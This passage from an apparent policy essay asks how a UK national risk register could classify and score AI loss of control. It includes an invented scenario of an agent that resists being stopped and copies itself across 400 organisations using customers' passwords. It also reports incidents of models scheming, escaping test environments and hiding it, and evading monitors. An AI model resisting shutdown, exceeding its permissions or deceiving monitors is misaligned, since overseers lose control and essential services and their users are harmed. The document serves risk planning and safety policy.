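The victims' defences matter as well. Narayan argued that standard precautions would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, but also told Parliament that the affected organisations had met their countries' cyber security standards. It was the AI operators who had not taken the precautions. A water company can't make an AI developer's laboratory safer, so it has to prepare for an AI agent as it would for a hacker.

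### The case for handling it as a threat

One argument is that officials should treat a system as an actor if it can make plans and respond to defenders, and should assess it by intent, capability and vulnerability. The head of MI5 seems to treat such systems as actors.

Only intent needs much adjustment. Officials could replace it with propensity, meaning how often a system takes a harmful action when it has the opportunity. Propensity may be easier to measure than a terrorist's intentions, because researchers can put the same model in the same situation a hundred times and count how often it takes the harmful action.

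In an invented example, AI agents across the water industry have ten opportunities a year to take a shortcut. They take it 5% of the time, and one attempt in ten gets past the companies' defences and cuts off a city's water. Each opportunity therefore has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage. Over two years, or 20 opportunities, the chance of at least one outage is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%, which would score 4 on the UK scale. If a new model took the shortcut only 1% of the time, the chance would fall to about 2% and the score to 3.

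The calculation assumes that the 20 opportunities are independent, which is doubtful if every company uses the same model, because a flaw that appears in one company could appear in all of them in the same week. Measured propensity may also be misleading. Anthropic had never tested a model in a situation like the ones that caused its incidents. One of its newer monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning made the harm look simulated.

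Chin objects to the language of threats because "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, and some AI risks don't clearly have one. A system could cause a sudden catastrophe without intending anything, if it were competent enough to carry out a plan that led to one. The objection to the word is fair, but it matters less for the method, because defenders need to know what a competent system might try next whether or not it has intentions in any deeper sense.

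The diplomatic risk seems more serious. Suppose AI agents from a Chinese company broke into a British hospital's computer systems during a badly run test. If the UK's plans treated every such intrusion as hostile, ministers might retaliate for something that nobody in China had ordered. Hugging Face went at least five days without knowing who was responsible, and a government under pressure might not wait that long.

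### The case for a third category

A government could instead add a category for harm that an AI system causes through its own choices. The MIT database shows that this is workable in theory. *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps*, an article in The Strategist, similarly lists unreliable agents, agents that exceed their authority, misuse of models and loss of control at AI laboratories as separate risks, and reports that experts assessed the likelihood of each.

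The advantage would be that officials could describe the evidence honestly, without pretending that an AI agent has a terrorist's motives or a pipe's failure rate. They could also give the assessment to specialists who study how models behave, rather than fit it into the work of an intelligence agency or an infrastructure team.

But the category might be hard to apply to real events. To decide whether a model chose to cause harm or made a mistake, investigators have to work out what it "knew". Anthropic read its models' reasoning, reran the incidents with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. The internal activity gave only weak evidence that what Mythos 5 stated differed from its internal state. AISI couldn't say when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. A duty officer in the Cabinet Office couldn't settle this in an afternoon if the company that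 built the model can't after weeks of work.

Supporters could avoid the problem by defining the category by conduct, so that it covers incidents in which a system took unauthorised steps to get round a control. Officials could check that from computer logs without taking a view on machine minds. Most of the 2026 incidents would qualify, but an agent misreading a pump sensor would not.

Even so, a new category would contain very few entries, perhaps only one. The UK register already lists a "malicious drone incident" among its accidents, so an entry can be assessed by a different method from the rest of its category.

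### The case for ignoring the cause

Another view is that the cause should not matter. Stix and colleagues define their degrees of loss of control by severity and persistence, and treat wrong goals and malfunctions as two possible triggers. They argue that giving systems the right goals wouldn't remove the risk, because malfunctions might still occur.

Barrett and colleagues favour a method from safety engineering that also makes the cause less important. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a city without water. They identify the dangerous states that could lead to those losses, such as no pressure in the main pipes, and then the commands that could produce those states, such as closing every valve at once. A device that physically prevents all the valves from closing together would protect the city whether the command came from a hacker, a confused agent or an agent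 with its own plans, so the same method can be used for both safety and security.

This method is probably the best one for a company that designs a water system. It shows how a loss could occur but not how often, so it doesn't give a register a likelihood. It also helps little when people have handed over decisions gradually, because there may be no single dangerous command to block.

The cause also matters to responders. If an agent has simply malfunctioned, switching it off may end the emergency. If an extremist is running it, they may start another within the hour. If the agent has been acting to avoid being switched off, engineers need to look for copies before they restore anything.

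Responders first need to find out whose system it is. OpenAI could stop its agents once it understood what they were doing, but Hugging Face could only defend itself. In the first few hours, a register entry that identified who could shut an agent down, and how to reach them at night, would help more than a correct answer about intent.

Officials can probably fit loss of control into the register's existing categories if they split it up. A system that a person deliberately releases or misdirects is a threat, an accident in a deployed agent is a hazard, and a gradual handover of control is a chronic risk. A system pursuing its own goals is harder to classify, but it fits better among the hazards than the threats, because the UK definition of a threat requires a human who intends the harm and the public needs to be able to read the entry. Officials should still score this case over two years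 and assume that the system will react to whatever defenders do.

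## What a register entry for loss of control would contain

The UK government could describe a loss of control in its usual format even though people disagree about how likely one is. The 2023 register describes each risk under headings for the scenario, the assumptions behind it, possible variations, the capabilities responders would need, and recovery. The illustrative entry below follows that layout, but its figures are invented and it is not an official assessment.

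### An illustrative entry: AI agent spreads across commercial systems

| Part of the entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A software company uses an AI agent to maintain its customers' computers. The agent treats attempts to stop it as faults to repair. It uses customers' passwords to copy itself to other systems and reaches 400 organisations in 36 hours. Its changes disrupt hospital records, pharmacy orders, card payments and food deliveries in several regions for six days. |
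| Assumptions | Nobody told the agent to spread. It can install programs without asking. The company notices the problem after a day. Copies run on rented servers in three countries. Electricity and phones keep working. |
| Variations | The agent runs on a model that anyone can download, so no developer can switch it off. A criminal releases it on purpose. |
| Response capabilities | Night-time contacts at AI developers and cloud companies; a way to cancel thousands of passwords quickly; paper procedures in hospitals and pharmacies; specialists who can search for copies |
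| Recovery | Most services return within six days. Checking for altered data and hidden copies takes three months. |
| Risk owner | Cabinet Office |

The Cabinet Office is the natural owner because AI strategy and the AI Security Institute (AISI) moved there in 2026. The health department and others would still be responsible for their own sectors.

The agent's permissions matter most among these assumptions. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, recommend looking at three things that people can control without understanding a model's inner workings: where and for what purpose they use it, what it can reach, and what it may do without permission. The agent would probably not get past the first customer if a person had to approve every program it installed. A hospital manager who reads the entry could check the permissions of the hospital's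 own agents, which is useful whatever the likelihood score.

The impact scores would be fairly easy to fill in.

| Dimension | Illustrative harm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 120 deaths and 350 other casualties, mostly from delayed treatment | 3 |
| Essential services | Several services fail in several regions for six days | 4 |
| Economy | £2.5 billion | 4 |
| Environment | None | 0 |
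| Security | Police systems slow down but keep working | 2 |
| Behaviour | People buy extra food and withdraw cash | 3 |
| International relations | Copies damage companies abroad | 3 |

Only the scores for deaths, casualties and cost follow from the government's published thresholds, and the rest are guesses. The scores average 2.7, but the most severe harms drive the official result, so the overall score would probably be 4 (significant), the same as for digital resilience failure. Officials would also describe who would suffer most, since the Cabinet Office collects evidence on how each scenario affects vulnerable people. In this scenario, those worst affected might include patients who need daily medicine and people with no cash at home.

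### Scoring it as a hazard

An entry that treats loss of control as a hazard needs an estimate of the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in five years. There is no public record of anything like it, so officials would have to start their estimate from much smaller incidents.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, has counted incidents of scheming, which is the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's users or developers don't want, and of related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports 698 such incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They were found in 183,420 transcripts, gathered by searching the social network X for screenshots and shared links that showed what AI systems had done. None was catastrophic. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period,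 while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government backs, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye.

A run of 698 incidents without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the incidents were independent, it would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 230 leads to a catastrophe. At 300 incidents a month, that upper limit would still allow more than one catastrophe a month.

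To get a five-year likelihood, officials would need to know what share of small incidents grow into the scenario. The table shows how much the likelihood depends on that share. The second column assumes 300 incidents a month for five years, and the third assumes the number doubles every year.

| Share that becomes the scenario | Steady number of incidents | Number doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
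| 1 in 10 million | 0.18% (score 1) | 1.1% (score 3) |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.8% (score 3) | 11% (score 4) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16% (score 4) | 67% (score 5) |

Nobody has measured this share, and it wouldn't stay constant, because a more capable agent is more likely to turn a small incident into a large one.

The counts include only what people on X noticed and chose to post, and a screenshot can be faked. Databases built from news reports are no better for this purpose because, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out, journalists favour novel or emotional stories over technical ones. The Observatory also calls any case with clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour a "loss-of-control incident", so the term covers far more than the scenario.

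Failure rates would help if officials knew how many agents were in use and what those agents were allowed to do. Officials can divide the number of railway accidents by the distance trains travel, but for AI agents they know of only some accidents and have no comparable measure of use. The rates from developers' own tests, which differed by a factor of nearly 2,000 between Anthropic and AISI, can't make up for the missing data.

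That leaves expert judgement. Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best. Stix and colleagues chose not to estimate the likelihood of any scenario. A panel of experts could still produce a figure, but they would mostly be guessing the share in the table's first column.

The five-year period makes this harder. If the cyber tasks that leading models can complete kept doubling in length every five months, they would be about 28 times as long after two years and about 4,000 times as long after five. It is hard to see how anyone could use incidents involving today's models to estimate a failure rate for the models available in five years.

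### Scoring it as a threat

If loss of control is classed as a threat, its entry needs a judgement of its likelihood over two years. That judgement would be based on the system's tendencies instead of an attacker's intent, and still on capability and the vulnerability of targets.

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, has already assessed agents in a similar way. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' permission. The report sorted its main findings into means, motive and opportunity, which are close to capability, intent and vulnerability. But the assessment covered only the month from 16 February to 16 March and concerned AI companies, so it can't show whether an agent could disrupt a hospital.

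There is some evidence for each of the three judgements:

- Tendencies. METR (2026), in a progress report that June, charted incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded what its user wanted and by how deceptive it was. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and hides the fact is more relevant to this entry than one that openly deletes the wrong file.
- Capability. The same report notes that agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, in some cases doing work that would take a person weeks. This shows skill at long tasks, but not that an agent could survive while several companies were trying to remove it.
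- Vulnerability. Officials would need to know how many hospitals, pharmacies and payment companies use agents that can change their systems, and how many share a supplier. No public figures seem to exist.

The government's research has the same gap. In a parliamentary answer on 5 March 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, said that AISI was studying the capabilities that could help AI evade human control and models' propensity to act against their operators' wishes. These are the first two judgements, but Narayan mentioned no work on the vulnerability of essential services.

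Suppose officials think there is a 60% chance that a widely used AI agent will resist being stopped and try to spread in the next two years. They give such an agent a 10% chance of reaching hundreds of organisations before anyone contains it. If it does, they think there is a 50% chance that essential services will fail for days. The chance of all three happening is 60% × 10% × 50%, or 3%, which gives a likelihood score of 3.

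Each of these figures could easily be wrong. If the plausible ranges were 30–90%, 2–40% and 20–70%, the result could be anything from 0.12% to 25.2%, which spans parts of all five likelihood bands.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from AI companies' assessments of their own models. In an August 2026 report on the risks from its systems, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's guide to the document.

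METR reviewed that judgement in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This would affect the threat score a good deal. In the invented calculation, the likelihood is low because capability is only 10%. If a new model raised capability to 40%, the likelihood would rise from 3% to 12% and the score from 3 to 4, even with no change in the system's tendencies or the hospitals' defences. An official who believed that safeguards were keeping the risk low might see no reason to reassess it when a more capable model came out.

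METR had reached a similar conclusion in its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition. It agreed that the risk from models automating research was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that claim. The register's confidence ratings are meant for cases like this, where an outside reviewer can agree with a score but consider the evidence poor, and the rating here would have to be low.

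Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers meant to block dangerous chemical and biological requests. According to the blog, the company then revised its assessment of that risk. This has little to do with agents that spread, but it suggests that officials shouldn't assume a safeguard works just because a company has installed it.

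Anthropic's rating of "low" can't go straight into the register, because "low" isn't a term on the government's probability yardstick. The rating was also for catastrophic harm from Anthropic's own models. The illustrative scenario is much less severe than many catastrophes, and any company's agent could cause it, so its likelihood should be higher.

### How the choice changes the entry

The classification would affect other parts of the entry as well as the score. The table uses the invented 3% estimate and, for the hazard score, assumes that the risk stays constant.

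| | As a hazard | As a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Five years | Two years |
| Likelihood | 7.3% (score 4) | 3% (score 3) |
| Main evidence | Incidents, failure rates and expert judgement | Tendencies, capability and vulnerability |
| Probable owner | Cabinet Office, with advice from AISI | The department responsible for cyber security, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre and MI5 |
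| Publication | Probably its own point on the chart | Possibly part of an average for cyber attacks |
| First response | Stop the agent and restore services | Also look for a culprit, preserve evidence and expect the agent to adapt |

The same belief therefore leads to a higher score when the risk is classed as a hazard. Agents are improving quickly, so the true five-year figure would probably be higher than 7.3%.

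Which department owns the risk could matter more than its score. A department that deals with cyber attacks would know how to remove an intruder but might wait for evidence that a hostile state was involved before treating the event as urgent. The Cabinet Office would have better contacts with AI developers. Whichever owned the risk would need the other's help within hours.

Calling the risk a hazard wouldn't make all the evidence public either. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from its public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An official who could read only the public version would probably be too optimistic.

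### Proposals for emergency plans

CLTR wants the government to have a right to such information. Its September 2025 report made 34 proposals for a planned AI bill, according to TIME. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary by Gevao, describes a framework modelled on the UK's plans for biological security. The government would obtain information about threats from advanced AI, require proportionate precautions, test the whole country's readiness with AI companies taking part, and have legal powers to direct those companies in a crisis. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and ministers could restrict access to a model.

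Shaffer Shane, who wrote the CLTR report, told TIME that ministers relying on decades-old laws might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". There is now an opportunity to change one of those laws, because the Cabinet Office has asked for views on its review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the national framework for responding to crises.

In the illustrative scenario, a power to restrict access would help if the agent depended on a model that a company ran on its own servers. It would not stop an agent that used a downloaded model, and a British order might not reach copies abroad. If 50 hospitals used the same model to schedule operations, switching it off everywhere would also disrupt them. The entry should therefore list the essential services that depend on each major model, so that ministers know which services a shutdown would affect.

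The RAND report by Somani and colleagues concentrates on detecting, escalating and containing an incident. It found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A register entry could set one, for example that an agent is still running in several organisations an hour after its operator tried to stop it. RAND also warns that firewalls and similar defences may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. It recommends that developers set out escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting.

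The speed of reporting would matter as much as the duty to report. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act allows two to 15 days to report serious incidents, but that responders may need to know within hours or minutes. In the example, a report on day 15 would arrive nine days after most services had recovered.

Apollo Research's proposals are more general. Stix and colleagues want emergency plans that cover a wide range of people and are easy to put into effect. They also want rules on where organisations may use AI, and close monitoring by people and AI. They see these plans as permanent because they expect malfunctions to remain possible.

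Most work on AI safety concerns prevention, and Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that very little deals with what to do after a system has escaped control. The paper proposes a framework for containing the system, neutralising it and making society more resilient. Chatham House (2026), a think tank on international affairs, adds practical tools such as shutdown procedures and automatic circuit breakers. It also recommends direct lines between experts in different countries, like the Cold War's "red phones". These lines would help on the first night of the scenario, when British officials might need a foreign cloud company to disconnect a server.

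Ministers had not adopted a plan of this kind when Narayan answered in March. He said the government would legislate on AI where needed, based on evidence of serious gaps. That condition is reasonable for most laws but awkward for a duty to report incidents, because without the duty much of the evidence stays inside companies.

### Whether the numbers would be arbitrary

At present, any single percentage would be largely arbitrary. An official could move the hazard score from 1 to 4 by changing one unmeasured figure, and the threat score could fall in any band. Combining the two methods wouldn't help, since both lack evidence about how a small incident becomes a large one.

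This is a good reason not to publish a precise score, but a weaker reason to leave out the entry. Officials could publish a wide range or no score at all, as they do for some existing risks. A hospital can rehearse six days without electronic records whether the chance of the scenario is 1% or 20%. RAND uses scenarios similarly in its "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants act as senior US national security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis.

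Officials could also publish a warning level. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes five, starting at level 0, meaning nobody has observed signs of loss of control in research, testing or real use. The incidents of summer 2026 are enough to rule out level 0. Officials can change the level within days of new evidence and without inventing a percentage, but they can't use it to judge whether loss of control deserves more money than flooding.

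The main drawback of an unscored entry is that ministers could ignore it more easily. Officials could reduce that risk by listing the missing evidence beside the entry, with a date for obtaining each item. A survey of the permissions that essential services give agents would be a sensible first item, because the government could do one without any advance in AI research.

### Whether publication could mislead

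Readers might take an official entry as a sign that the government expects AI systems to escape. Stix and colleagues also worry about "crying wolf", where people use "loss of control" for events that fall well short of it and the public may come to see the whole subject as speculative. The Observatory's figures carry this risk, because a headline about 300 loss-of-control incidents in a month could alarm people who don't know that many involved fairly minor rule-breaking.

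An entry could also give false reassurance. A company might take a low likelihood as evidence that its safeguards were good, when METR made a similar judgement because the models weren't yet capable enough.

Careful wording would deal with much of this. The entry should say how severe an incident must be to count, and give the reason for any likelihood range and the date of the evidence. Careful wording also matters during an emergency, and Chatham House wants officials ready to explain an AI crisis without causing panic or blaming the wrong party. Withholding the entry would avoid some confusion now, but ministers would have to explain loss of control to the public for the first time during a crisis.

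The government would have to leave out some details, such as which suppliers could spread an AI agent to the most hospitals. It already does this for attacks on infrastructure.

### Whether existing entries already cover it

Most of the illustrative entry could also apply to other risks in the register. Paper prescriptions, cash and backup records would also help after a faulty update or an ordinary cyber attack. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, which makes general resilience more valuable than a plan for one scenario.

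But general plans may be less complete than this argument assumes. The National Audit Office found that central government did not fully know whether sectors would use general or specific plans in a severe space weather emergency, and that exercises to test the plans had been limited. If officials don't fully know which plans sectors would use for a risk that has been in the register for years, they can't be confident that general plans would work against an AI agent.

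Some of the response also depends on the cause. After a faulty update, engineers can restore a backup. In the illustrative scenario, a hidden copy of the agent could use the restored passwords to spread again. Responders would have to cancel the passwords first, find every copy, and persuade cloud companies to disconnect servers whose owners might have done nothing wrong. The register's cyber attack entries are closer to this scenario, but most cover one sector, while the agent disrupts several at once.

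Officials could compromise by listing two scenarios under one risk, as the government does for floods. Digital resilience failure is number 42 in the 2026 register, so the present scenario could become 42a and loss of control could be added as 42b. The two could share most of their plans for keeping services running, and 42b would need only a page or so on stopping the agent. That would be much less work than a new category, and would give someone in government the job of finding out who could switch the agent off.
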